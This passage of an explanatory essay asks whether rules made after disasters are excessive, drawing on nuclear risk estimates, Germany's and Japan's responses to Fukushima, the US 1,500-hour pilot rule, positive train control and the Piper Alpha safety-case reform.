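Safety engineers usually estimate these risks with probabilistic risk assessment instead. They list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results. This method gives much lower figures than the accident record does. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) cites manufacturers' and operators' estimates for three reactor designs, which range from 1 to about 7 core-damage accidents per ten million reactor-years. It counts eight such accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years. At the lowest claimed rate, the expected number over the same reactor-years would be 0.0015.

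Raju concludes that the industry's figures are almost certainly wrong. Although the accidents happened in older reactors and the figures describe newer designs, he argues that the figures conflict with the accident record even if safety has improved exponentially over time. His argument is persuasive as a criticism of the method's general record, but less so for a design that departs sharply from its predecessors, because there is little operating experience to support or contradict the figures.

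Fukushima's backup generators show how risk estimates can go wrong when they assume that failures are independent. Raju notes that the plant had 13 backup generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Suppose each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

An accident that confirms a danger once thought unlikely can justify a much larger change in a risk estimate than one more entry in a long record of familiar failures. Suppose an engineer is 99 percent sure that nothing can disable all her generators at once, and gives a 1 percent chance that a flood could do so once in a thousand years. Her estimate of losing them all is then about 1 in 100,000 per year. If a flood does disable them all, she becomes practically certain that the danger is real, and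 her estimate rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000. Thousands of years of data on individual generator failures shouldn't make her revise it less, because they don't show what could make the generators fail together.

It is less clear how much of this was new in 2011. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out that scientists had documented waves over ten metres high in the area by the 1980s, after the plant was built, and that the operator and the Japanese regulator ignored this. Somebody who knew the scientific record had little to learn about tsunamis from the accident. The surprise was that a regulator in a rich democracy had failed to act on a known hazard. Bizet and Lévêque (2016) draw the same lesson in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, where they note that risk assessments assume that operators comply fully with safety standards and that engineers have anticipated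 everything that could go wrong.

On this reading, the estimate should rise most for plants with outdated hazard studies or weak regulators, and much less for others. Critics and defenders of Germany's nuclear phase-out disagree about how much German reactors had in common with Fukushima. The estimate should fall again where operators correct the fault. In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) attribute 95 percent of the risk to factors they class as exogenous. They calculate that designs which address these factors could reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to about one every 300 years worldwide. The 2017 estimate by Wheatley and colleagues implies an average of one every 90 to 220 years.

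Wheatley and colleagues report two arguments that specialists in risk assessment make in defending their method against the statisticians. The specialists say that many assessments cover only faults that begin inside the plant during normal operation, so comparing them with a record that includes tsunamis is unfair. They also say that the industry modifies its reactors after each accident, so the next accident happens in a different fleet. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers successfully estimate losses for firms that learn from their mistakes. Both sides have a point, but a regulator who treats an assessment that excludes floods as an estimate of total risk will be wrong however much the method is refined.

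Even a government that accepts the highest plausible estimate of risk still has to decide how to respond. Bizet and Lévêque calculated the expected cost of accidents for a new reactor in Britain. They assumed one large release of radiation per ten million reactor-years based on the manufacturer's figures, and one per ten thousand based on the accident record. They put the damage from a large release at €180 billion. Using the accident record, accidents add an expected €1.70 to the cost of each megawatt-hour of electricity, or €7 if wider economic effects are included. They consider this small compared with the cost of building a plant. A government that gives extra weight to catastrophes could reasonably disagree, but it would do so because of its values, not because Fukushima had changed the probability of an accident.

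### What an accident signals

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in the 1980s that people judge an accident partly by what they think it implies about future risk, which he called its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm, because railways are familiar and people already know that trains sometimes crash. A small accident at a nuclear plant or a genetics laboratory can cause far more alarm, because people take it as a warning that experts don't understand the technology well enough to control it.

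In terms of the gamma rule, the public treats railways as a risk with a large *a* and reactors as one with a small *a*. That is often sensible, and it makes the death toll a poor measure of how much people can learn from an accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet Wheatley and colleagues credit it with bringing control-room simulators, risk models for individual plants and new emergency instructions. The median cost of events above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, though better reporting of small events may explain some of that fall. The largest accidents became more extreme, so the reforms evidently didn't fix every problem.

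Slovic's signal value describes what people perceive, however, and a cascade of alarm can make an accident seem more informative than it is. To judge how informative it is, investigators have to find out what failed and whether other plants or aircraft share the fault, which can take years. The TWA 800 investigation took four. Until the cause is known, a careful estimate has to give some weight to each plausible explanation. An authority that must act at once should therefore prefer measures that would help under several of these explanations and that it can withdraw later.

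## Was Germany's nuclear phase-out after Fukushima an overreaction?

Germany's first response to Fukushima was reversible. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month suspension of a recent law that let German reactors run longer. The next day the authorities ordered the seven oldest reactors offline for checks. By August, parliament had closed eight reactors for good and set closing dates for the other nine. Critics of rules made after disasters often cite the phase-out, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and air pollution from coal kills people.

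### Three laws in ten years

Germans had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s, and fallout from the Chernobyl accident in 1986 hardened the opposition. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens banned new reactors and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. Owners could transfer allowances, usually from an older reactor to a newer one. The law set no closing dates, but at normal output the last reactor would have shut in about 2022.

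Merkel's centre-right coalition enlarged the allowances in late 2010. Reactors that had started up by 1980 got about eight more years and newer ones about fourteen, which moved the last closures into the 2030s. The tsunami struck three months after this extension.

An estimated 250,000 people then joined protests across the country, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019). Merkel's party also faced an election on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, a state with four reactors, and lost power there to a coalition led by the Greens.

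The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the new law on 30 June by a large majority, and it came into force on 6 August. It cancelled the 2010 additions, kept the 2002 allowances and set a final shutdown date for each remaining reactor, the latest at the end of 2022. After Russia cut its gas deliveries that year, the government let the last three reactors run through the winter. Their owners shut them down on 15 April 2023.

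### What the two commissions found

Two commissions advised the government in the spring of 2011. On 17 March, the Bundestag asked for an independent commission to carry out a new risk analysis of every German nuclear plant, according to a translation in testimony by BREDL (2011), an American environmental group. The Federal Environment Ministry gave its order to the Reactor Safety Commission, a standing panel of experts, on the same day, according to the ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*. The panel's chairman presented the results two months later.

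According to a later government report, BMUV (2012), the panel considered a complete loss of power, a loss of cooling water, aircraft crashes, explosions, terrorism and damage from a neighbouring reactor, besides earthquakes and floods. The plants' operators carried out the checks themselves. The panel then did a quick review of their answers on paper, without a fresh inspection, using documents from state regulators and expert organisations.

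The panel concluded that German plants had better protection than Fukushima Daiichi against flooding and loss of electrical power, the two failures behind the meltdowns. Safety margins beyond the licence requirements varied between plants, but not simply by age or type. The panel's most serious reservations concerned aircraft crashes, where it lacked proof that four of the older reactors met even the lowest of its three protection levels. This weakness was real but not new, since regulators had known for decades that the earliest plants were designed before Germany required protection against crashing military jets.

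Accounts of the review differed widely. *Raport komisji eksperckiej ds. bezpieczeństwa reaktorów* (2011), from the Warsaw institute OSW, reported that none of the 17 reactors had passed, which makes sense only if passing means reaching the panel's highest level on every point. Mohrbach (2011), writing in a German nuclear trade journal, considered a course of events like Fukushima's practically impossible in German plants, but that judgment does not cover other kinds of accidents. The panel did not say whether any reactor should close. Umweltbundesamt's *RSK-Bericht zur Überprüfung der Kernkraftwerke vorgelegt* notes that the panel's 116-page report contains no specific recommendation on the seven oldest reactors.

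The other body was the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, which Merkel appointed in early April. Its report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), appeared on 30 May. The 17 members included a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who had written a famous book about risk, and Jürgen Hambrecht of the chemical company BASF. They held that Fukushima had changed how people perceived the risks of nuclear power but had not changed the risks themselves.

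They gave three reasons for the change in perception. The accident had happened in a country as technically capable as Germany. Weeks later, nobody could say how it would end or what it would cost. The wave was larger than the plant's designers had planned for, which cast doubt on calculations that treat such events as negligible. Some members rejected nuclear power outright because its worst accidents have no clear limit, while others preferred to weigh it against the alternatives. Both groups agreed that Germany could replace nuclear power with less dangerous sources within about a decade.

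Neither commission identified a new hazard in a German plant. The government changed its judgement of how much risk was acceptable and how far to trust the engineers' calculations. The loss of trust was partly a response to evidence, since Japan's regulator had ignored a documented tsunami risk. But that was a reason to check whether German regulators had ignored anything similar, and the Reactor Safety Commission had just given a fairly reassuring answer on flooding and power supply. A moratorium followed by a review is a sensible response to an accident, provided that the reactors can restart if the result is good, but it is hard to see what result would have led to a restart in 2011.

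### What replaced the reactors

To measure what the closures did, Jarvis and colleagues estimated how every large power plant would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. A simple comparison of Germany before and after 2011 can't isolate that effect, because between 2010 and 2017 the country's renewable capacity also rose from 52 to 112 gigawatts, coal became much cheaper and dozens of power stations opened or closed.

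Jarvis and colleagues had hourly output for individual plants only from 2015 onwards, about 4.5 million observations. They used these to train a random forest, which builds many decision trees and combines their predictions. Each tree sorts the data by conditions such as electricity demand, weather and a plant's fuel costs, and predicts what share of its capacity the plant will use. They treated every border connection as another power plant, with positive output when Germany imports electricity and negative output when it exports.

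They then used the model to simulate each hour from 2010 to 2017 twice. In one simulation, the reactors closed on their actual dates. In the other, the reactors that closed in 2011, 2015 and 2017 kept running at an average of 80 percent of capacity, which left less demand for other plants to meet. The difference between the simulations is the estimated effect of the closures. To test the model, they repeatedly held back a fifth of the data and predicted it from the rest. The predictions accounted for 61 percent of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93 percent of that in their annual averages, so the yearly totals are much more reliable than the hourly results.

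On this estimate, the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 terawatt-hours more than it otherwise would have, net imports 10.2 more and gas 8.3 more. Wholesale electricity prices were nearly 4 percent higher.

To estimate deaths, Jarvis and colleagues multiplied the extra fuel each plant burned by that plant's reported emissions. They then applied an earlier estimate of the health damage from the nearest large European coal plant that had one. This gave more than 1,100 additional deaths a year, which they valued at $7.9 million each. The working paper's full account for an average year follows.

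| Effect of the closures | Cost in billions of 2017 dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Higher operating costs, including imports | 1.6 |
| Climate damage from 36.3 million more tonnes of CO2 | 1.8 |
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Avoided accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | 12.2 |

Deaths make up over 70 percent of the total, so the result depends on how accurately they can be estimated. As a check, Jarvis and colleagues linked readings from pollution monitors near the plants to daily output, then applied published mortality rates to people living within 20 kilometres. This put the damage from deaths at $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths a year at the same value per death, compared with 1,100 in their main estimate. They call the two results "remarkably consistent" and prefer the larger because it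 covers more pollutants and takes better account of how pollution travels. A factor of two is not unusual in this kind of work, but it means the figure of 1,100 depends heavily on which of two reasonable methods is used.

### Why the published estimate is lower

The final version of the study, published by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, puts the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Currency explains a little of the gap from the earlier estimate of $12.2 billion, which was worth about €10.8 billion in 2017. In *Out of phase*, a summary for general readers, Deschenes (2022) mentions data up to 2019, two years more than before, and results that hold even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

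Renewables alone probably can't account for the rest. When the working paper allowed for them, its total fell only to $10.4 billion, or about €9 billion. The dollar value assigned to a life matters much more. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development puts it at about $3 million for Germany, and using that figure lowers the working paper's total to $6.4 billion, or roughly €5.7 billion, near the middle of the published range.

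The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the working paper. The published abstract attributes most of the cost to deaths but doesn't give a number of deaths. If each death is still valued at $7.9 million, and deaths make up more than half of a total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion, there could be anywhere from about 200 to 1,100 deaths a year. A lower value per death would allow for more deaths.

Estimates by other groups differ even more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) attributes 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to the phase-out in total. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, puts the toll at 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes by March 2026. Neither the longer period nor disagreement about how dangerous air pollution is can explain a fourfold difference in emissions,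 so the groups must have made very different assumptions about which power stations would have run less.

CREA's *Health Impacts of Germany's Proposed Coal Power Plant Emissions Limits* projects 26,000 deaths from all of Germany's coal plants between 2022 and 2038, or about 1,500 a year. WePlanet attributes slightly more deaths a year to the phase-out alone, although Germany burned more coal in the years WePlanet's estimate covers. The evidence supports an estimate of several hundred deaths a year from the phase-out in the 2010s, and possibly over a thousand.

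### The exit was already law

Defenders of the phase-out can reasonably reply to all of these totals that most of the reactors closed in 2011 were already near the end of their lives under the 2002 law. According to projections from the time, seven of the eight would have used up their electricity allowances by about 2012. The 2011 law also kept those allowances, so the two laws permitted nearly the same amount of nuclear electricity in total.

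Jarvis and colleagues instead assume that the closed reactors would have run until at least 2017. That matches the law in force on the day before the earthquake, so it is the right comparison for measuring what the government gave up that spring, but it may overstate what Germany lost because of Fukushima. The Social Democrats and Greens had opposed the extension and challenged it in court, and might have repealed it on returning to power. If they had, much of the loss attributed to Fukushima would have come from a decision that an earlier government made with Chernobyl in mind, which could still have been an overreaction to that accident.

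Another weakness of the baseline is that it includes output from two reactors, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, that had been almost entirely idle since faults in 2007. *Conséquences de l'accident de Fukushima sur la politique énergétique Allemande* (Guidez and Chezel, 2011), a note from the French embassy in Berlin, points out that only 15 of Germany's 17 reactors produced its 139 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity in 2010. The two idle reactors made up about a quarter of the capacity lost when eight reactors closed. At 80 percent of capacity, they would have supplied about 15 of the 53 terawatt-hours that the model restores. Their owner hoped to restart them, but if it had failed, the true cost of the closures would be as much as a quarter lower. Germany's actual nuclear output fell by about 40 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2012.

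Defenders also note that coal plants generated about as much in 2017 as in 2010, while renewables grew enough to make up for the reactors. This is true, but with the reactors still running, the same wind and solar power could have displaced coal. The phase-out may have encouraged people to build renewables, and the government did raise its 2020 target for them from 30 to 35 percent of electricity. Jarvis and colleagues allowed for this effect in their $10.4 billion estimate. They add that Germany guaranteed renewable producers a price above the market's, so most investors had the same reason to build with or without the reactors.

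The climate cost is more open to dispute. The European Union caps power station emissions with tradable permits, so a German coal plant that emits more may leave fewer permits for everyone else. Under a strict cap, this would offset most of the $1.8 billion cost. But companies held a large surplus of permits in those years, which made the cap loose, so some of the cost was probably real. The cap doesn't change the number of deaths, which depends on local pollution.

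A fair verdict should also use only what ministers could have known in 2011. Coal and gas plants then cost about the same to run. Over the next four years, coal prices fell steeply while gas prices rose, so the replacement electricity was dirtier than a careful forecaster would have expected. But researchers had documented the harm from burning coal long before 2011, and the government, which had asked two commissions about reactors, could have asked another to study what would replace them.

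### How likely would an accident have to be?

Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the phase-out avoids accidents and waste worth $0.2 billion a year, which looks very small beside the possible damage from a meltdown. Their estimate uses a value of about $3 per megawatt-hour, within the range of earlier studies. At $30, far above that range, the benefit is still only $2 billion. If we combine all the assumptions that favor the phase-out (more renewables, the low value of life and the high value for accidents), simple arithmetic still gives a cost of roughly $4 billion a year. Avoiding new waste adds little to the benefit because Germany has to store decades of existing waste anyway.

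They also calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. For the cost of an accident like Fukushima, they used $750 billion, the upper end of an estimate by the Japan Center for Economic Research. The Japanese government projected $188 billion in 2016, according to *The unsustainable legacy of the Nuclear Age* (2018). Even at $750 billion, the chance of such an accident in Germany would have to be one in three over the 21 years.

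The accident record suggests a much lower chance. Wheatley and colleagues later estimated an even chance of such a loss somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so if they were as dangerous as the average, the chance of such a loss there over the 21 years was between 0.4 and 1 percent. At the lowest published cost of the phase-out, €3 billion a year, the break-even chance falls to about one in ten, which is still about ten times the top of that range.

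A defender of the phase-out can reply that an accident in densely populated Germany might cost far more than Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the radiation out to sea. With a 1 percent chance of an accident and the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost, an accident would have to cause about $7 trillion in damage for the phase-out to break even. That is nearly twice Germany's annual output in 2011. A 2011 study by an insurance research company in Leipzig, done for the German renewable energy association, put the maximum damage at a similar amount, about €6 trillion. But the study described an extreme case, and most accidents at least as costly as Fukushima would do far less damage.

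This is the best quantitative defence, and it has some force. Wheatley and colleagues found a pattern of losses with no finite average unless one assumes a limit on the worst accident, so expected damage depends heavily on that limit. Jarvis and colleagues accept that aversion to catastrophe could in principle justify the phase-out, but think the aversion would have to be extreme. It would also need to be consistent. The phase-out almost certainly causes hundreds of additional deaths every year, while the accident it guards against would most likely never happen.

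### What the Constitutional Court decided

Three of the reactor owners, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, challenged the 2011 law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. They argued that parliament had taken their property even though its own experts had found no new evidence of danger.

In its judgment of 6 December 2016 (1 BvR 2821/11), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected most of the nuclear companies' challenge. It held that parliament could speed up the phase-out in response to Fukushima even without new findings about hazards in German plants. Nuclear power carries a small risk of extreme damage, and the constitution largely lets elected representatives decide how much of that risk the country should tolerate. They may consider that the public has become less willing to accept it. The court also found that the law was not an expropriation, because the state had restricted the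 companies' property without acquiring it.

But it required compensation in certain cases. Some companies had relied on the 2010 extension to invest in their plants during the few months it lasted. The new closing dates also left RWE and Vattenfall with allowances from 2002 that they could no longer use in their own reactors. This was the main way the 2011 law went further than the 2002 law. After another round in court, the government agreed in 2021 to pay the four nuclear companies about €2.4 billion.

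The court ruled on who may decide and on what grounds. It did not consider how many people would die from coal smoke, so its judgment doesn't settle whether the decision was wise. Courts were stricter about the moratorium, holding that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it ordered RWE's two Biblis reactors offline in March 2011, partly because it had not given the company a hearing.

Public acceptance is also an unstable basis for a permanent decision. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of German residents supported the phase-out. By April 2023, after a winter of fear about gas supplies, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent opposed closing the last three reactors. Another vivid event had changed which danger came to mind. By then, the companies had dismantled parts of several of the reactors they closed in 2011.

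Measured against the law in force in early 2011, the early closures look like an overreaction on most reasonable assumptions. Their cost, even at the low end of the published range, exceeded the harm they could be expected to prevent. They changed much less relative to the 2002 law, so the case against them is weaker on that comparison. The hardest decision to defend on safety grounds is closing the reactors before the coal plants, which were killing more people.

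### Japan's shutdown

Japan had far more reason than Germany to change its rules, because its own regulator was at fault. It also reacted more sharply. It had 54 reactors before the accident, and by May 2012 none was running. Two restarted and ran for about a year, and then the country had no nuclear electricity from September 2013 until August 2015. A new regulator wrote stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, which each reactor had to meet before restarting.

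Utilities burned imported fuel instead and raised their prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that households then used less electricity, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, there were around 4,500 additional deaths nationwide.

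Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka studied the government's campaigns to save electricity, which set different targets for different regions. Deaths rose more where the targets were stricter, especially on very hot days, because people used their air conditioners less. He and Tanaka estimated several thousand deaths a year. The two estimates can't simply be added together, since both studies measure the effects of using less electricity in the same years. Both also depend on separating the effects of the shutdown from everything else that changed after an earthquake that killed about 18,000 people. But cold and heat are well-established causes of death among old people, and the two studies reached similar conclusions using different methods.

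The evacuation around the plant caused deaths that are easier to trace. Authorities in Fukushima prefecture have certified more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, mostly of old people whose health failed after they left home or lost their usual care. Not all of them were fleeing radiation, but neighbouring Miyagi prefecture has fewer than 1,000 such deaths, even though the tsunami killed about six times as many people there. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found that residents of nursing homes near the plant died at 2.7 times the usual rate after evacuation. The government has attributed one death to radiation, that of a plant worker with lung cancer.

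It was reasonable to evacuate some people, because in the first days officials did not know how much radiation would escape, and some of those living closest could have received dangerous doses. Officials are more open to criticism for moving frail patients in haste and without medical care, when sheltering them for a few days would have been safer, and for keeping some areas closed for years after radiation had fallen to low levels.

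Japan's shutdown may well have killed more people per year than Germany's, but Japan could reverse it. By the end of 2025 it had restarted 14 reactors under the new standards. In January 2026 the owner of Fukushima Daiichi restarted one of its reactors for the first time since the accident, at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. In its 2025 energy plan, the government dropped an earlier promise to rely on nuclear power as little as possible and set a target of getting about a fifth of the country's electricity from it in 2040.

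Germany still has no operating reactors and no active plan to restart or replace any. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since 2025, has criticised the phase-out, but his coalition has not reversed it. The country plans to close its last coal plants by 2038, 15 years after it closed its last reactors.

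## Are rules made after disasters usually excessive, misdirected or overdue?

Germany's and Japan's reactions to Fukushima both did serious harm, but one accident can't show how governments usually respond to disasters, and rules in other industries have turned out very differently. After an airliner crashed in 2009, Congress adopted a rule that largely failed to address the cause. After a train collision in 2008, it chose a remedy that addresses the cause but costs far more than regulators expected it to save. Britain's worst offshore disaster led to a reform that the government could have made years earlier.

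### The 1,500-hour rule

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The control column began to shake, which warns pilots that the wings are about to lose lift. A pilot should respond by lowering the nose and adding power. The captain pulled back instead, and the aircraft stalled and fell on a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The NTSB, in *Loss of Control on Approach*, named the captain's reaction to the warning as the probable cause. It also blamed the crew for not monitoring their airspeed and for chatting during the approach, and the airline for poor procedures for icy conditions.

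In August 2010 Congress required every airline first officer, or co-pilot, to hold the same certificate as a captain, which normally takes at least 1,500 hours of flying. Regional airlines had often hired pilots with as few as 250. But according to the NTSB's report, the captain in the Colgan crash had flown 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, so both exceeded the new minimum.

Supporters of the rule point out that both pilots had fewer flight hours than it requires when Colgan hired them, but this is a weak argument for it. The first officer had 1,470 hours, so the rule would have delayed her by a few weeks. The captain had 618. At 500 hours a year, the pace the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assumes, he would have needed nearly two more years and might not have been a captain by 2009. But he went on to fly more than 2,700 hours for Colgan and still pulled the controls the wrong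 way.

His record pointed to a more specific problem. He had failed three FAA flight tests before he applied to Colgan, and he mentioned only one on his application. He failed a fourth in 2007. The NTSB had already asked the FAA in 2005 to make airlines obtain such records before hiring, and to require extra training for pilots who struggle. After the crash it repeated both requests and made 25 new recommendations, on subjects such as stall training, low-airspeed warnings and fatigue, but none for more total flight hours.

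The FAA had to put the law into effect, and it published its estimates in *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013).

| Part of the reform | Cost | Safety benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's certificate for first officers | $6,374 million | None identified |
| Fewer hours for military pilots and aviation graduates | Saves $2,309 million | Not estimated separately |
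| New training course and a qualification for each aircraft type | $313 million | $577 million |

The FAA's accident investigators attributed the crashes in which the first officer had under 1,500 hours to problems that the new training would address, so they attributed no benefit to the hours requirement. The same office thought that more experience would have changed the outcome of three accidents in which neither pilot met the new minimum for the job, so the requirement may have some benefit. But even if it produced the whole $577 million benefit, that would be only about a seventh of its cost after the savings.

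The pilots' union, ALPA, regards the safety record since then as proof that the rule works. In *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, an article for the union, Perkinson (2026) reports nearly 1,100 deaths in the 20 years before the law and a 99.8 percent fall in the fatality rate from 2010 to 2024. Even including the 67 deaths at Washington in 2025, the average yearly toll has fallen by more than 90 percent.

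The improvement is real, but it started too early for the hours requirement to explain all of it. American passenger airlines had no fatal crash in the four and a half years before the requirement took effect in August 2013. Some airlines may have begun hiring more experienced pilots as soon as Congress passed the law, but the law also led to better pilot records, stricter limits on working hours and new training. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) requires airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls and monitor the flight, and to give remedial training. These measures are much closer to what went wrong at Buffalo than the hours requirement is. Flying's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training* notes that nobody has tied the improvement to the hours requirement with solid data.

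A direct comparison of pilots gives the rule little support. *A Measure of Time* (Werfelman, 2012) describes an Australian study in which observers sat in on 287 ordinary airline flights. First officers with 1,500 hours or fewer flew approaches as well as those with more. Crews that paired an experienced captain with a low-hour first officer scored worse on monitoring and cross-checking. This difference matters because poor monitoring contributed to the Colgan crash, but the researchers thought it could be due to chance. Only 17 percent of the first officers were in the low-hour group. The observers also saw no emergencies, so the study can't show how inexperienced pilots respond to a stall.

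The rule may also have helped indirectly. The Air Current suggests that it gave pilots more power to push back against their employers, since airlines can't easily replace them. Colgan's first officer had earned $15,800 the year before the crash, and she reached work by flying overnight from Seattle on two cargo planes. *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that average starting pay for regional first officers rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024. Better-paid pilots can afford to live near their base or rent a bed there, but the report attributes the rise to airlines competing for pilots after the pandemic. A regulator that wants rested pilots can also set rules about rest directly. When pilots are scarce, airlines also run fewer flights. One large airline told the auditors that it had withdrawn regional service from 29 airports in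 2022, though the report also lists other reasons for such cuts.

Officials have found the requirement hard to relax. In 2022 Republic Airways asked to hire graduates of its own training programme at 750 hours, the minimum for military pilots. The FAA refused, saying that this would reduce safety (Koenig, 2022). Congress then ordered the agency to set up an alternative training route by November 2024, but the FAA had not issued the requirements for that route by February 2026. Bryan Bedford, who ran Republic when it made its request, now heads the FAA and told senators in December 2025 that he fully supports the rule.

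When Congress left the choice to the FAA, the agency weighed costs against benefits. After the Colgan crash, it wrote new limits on pilots' working hours but did not apply them to cargo airlines. It estimated in *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014) that including cargo airlines would cost $452 million and bring benefits of about $3 million.

### Automatic brakes for trains

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that the driver had been sending text messages and missed the signal. It added that positive train control, a system that stops a train automatically when the driver doesn't, would have prevented the collision.

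The NTSB had been asking for such a system since a 1969 collision in Connecticut. Thirty-four days after Chatsworth, Congress required railways to install it by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or the most poisonous gases. Regulators also addressed the immediate cause much more cheaply, by banning train crews from using personal phones on duty.

In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that, over 20 years, positive train control would cost about $9.6 billion and bring safety benefits of about $440 million, both discounted at 7 percent a year. The agency thought the system might also let railways run more trains on the same track, which would narrow the gap, but the railways doubted it.

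The accident record leads to a similar conclusion. The NTSB has counted 154 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented. They killed about 300 people, or around six a year, and injured more than 6,800. The system's estimated cost is equivalent to about $900 million a year, or $150 million per death prevented, compared with just under $1 million for the automatic braking standard for cars. Counting injuries and wrecked trains would lower the system's figure, but not by enough to make the two comparable.

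The best argument for the system is that it might prevent a freight disaster. A collision in a city could rupture a tank car of chlorine, even though no catastrophe of that kind has happened in fifty years. At $10 million per life, the system would have to prevent 90 deaths a year to justify its cost on lives alone. It would reach that number if it prevented the six deaths a year in the record and, once every twenty years, a disaster that would kill about 1,700 people. Legislators could reasonably worry about such a disaster, but they would need evidence that it is anywhere near that likely.

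Railways missed the first deadline for positive train control, and Congress moved it to 2018, with extensions to 2020. In December 2017 an Amtrak train took a curve near DuPont, Washington, at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing three people on a line where the system was not yet working. Two months later, two Amtrak employees died in South Carolina when their train ran through a misaligned switch into a parked freight train. The track's owner had turned off the signals there so that workers could install positive train control.

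The railways finished the work in December 2020, on about 57,500 miles of track. It is hard to say how many lives the system has saved since, because collisions of this type were already rare and most of the trains it brakes would not have crashed anyway. Three freight trains collided in Pennsylvania in March 2024 on track that had the system, because it doesn't stop a train that is moving slowly toward another under orders to proceed with care. It also does little to prevent deaths at level crossings, which number more than 200 a year, or deaths of trespassers on the tracks. Together these account for well over 90 percent of American rail deaths.

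### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump, and gas leaked out and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to send oil and gas into the pipelines that connected them to Piper Alpha. The disaster killed 167 men, many of whom died from smoke in the living quarters while waiting for helicopters that could not land.

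A judge, Lord Cullen, led a public inquiry and reported in November 1990. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. The most important was to require a safety case, a document in which the operator explains how a major accident could happen on its platform and shows that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under regulations made in 1992, nobody could operate a platform until the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules about equipment, and they worked for the same ministry that promoted oil production.

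Little of this was new. Britain had required similar documents from large chemical plants on land since 1984. After a platform capsized in 1980, killing 123 people, Norway had moved toward making offshore companies analyse their own risks. Also in 1980, two trade unionists on a British government committee argued in a dissenting note that the Health and Safety Executive should take over offshore safety. Ministers sided with the majority and did not transfer responsibility.

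It is harder to tell whether safety cases work. Britain has had no comparable platform disaster since 1988, but it also had none in the twenty years before that. Reported oil and gas leaks fell by more than half between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, but production also fell steeply. Inspections between 2004 and 2007 found badly maintained safety equipment on many platforms, all of which had accepted safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that there was very little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, and that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to overlook signs that it isn't.

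A comparison with the United States is more encouraging. American regulators did not adopt safety cases after Piper Alpha. In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. The commission that investigated it found that offshore workers in American waters had died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked from 2004 to 2009, often while working for the same companies. Weather, working methods and differences in how countries count deaths may explain some of that gap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety cases.

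The industry's trade association estimated that companies spent about £1 billion on safety measures soon after the Piper Alpha disaster, including valves that cut off pipelines in an emergency. If those measures prevented one more accident like it, they cost about £6 million per life saved. That figure leaves out the value of the platform, and the loss of Piper Alpha cost insurers more than £1 billion. The reform was probably worth the money, and it would have been worth more if it had been made in 1980, before the disaster.

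The inquiry took more than two years, whereas Congress mandated positive train control within five weeks. But completing an investigation first doesn't guarantee that the rule will address the right problem. The NTSB finished its Colgan report six months before Congress chose the 1,500-hour requirement.

### What a year of life costs

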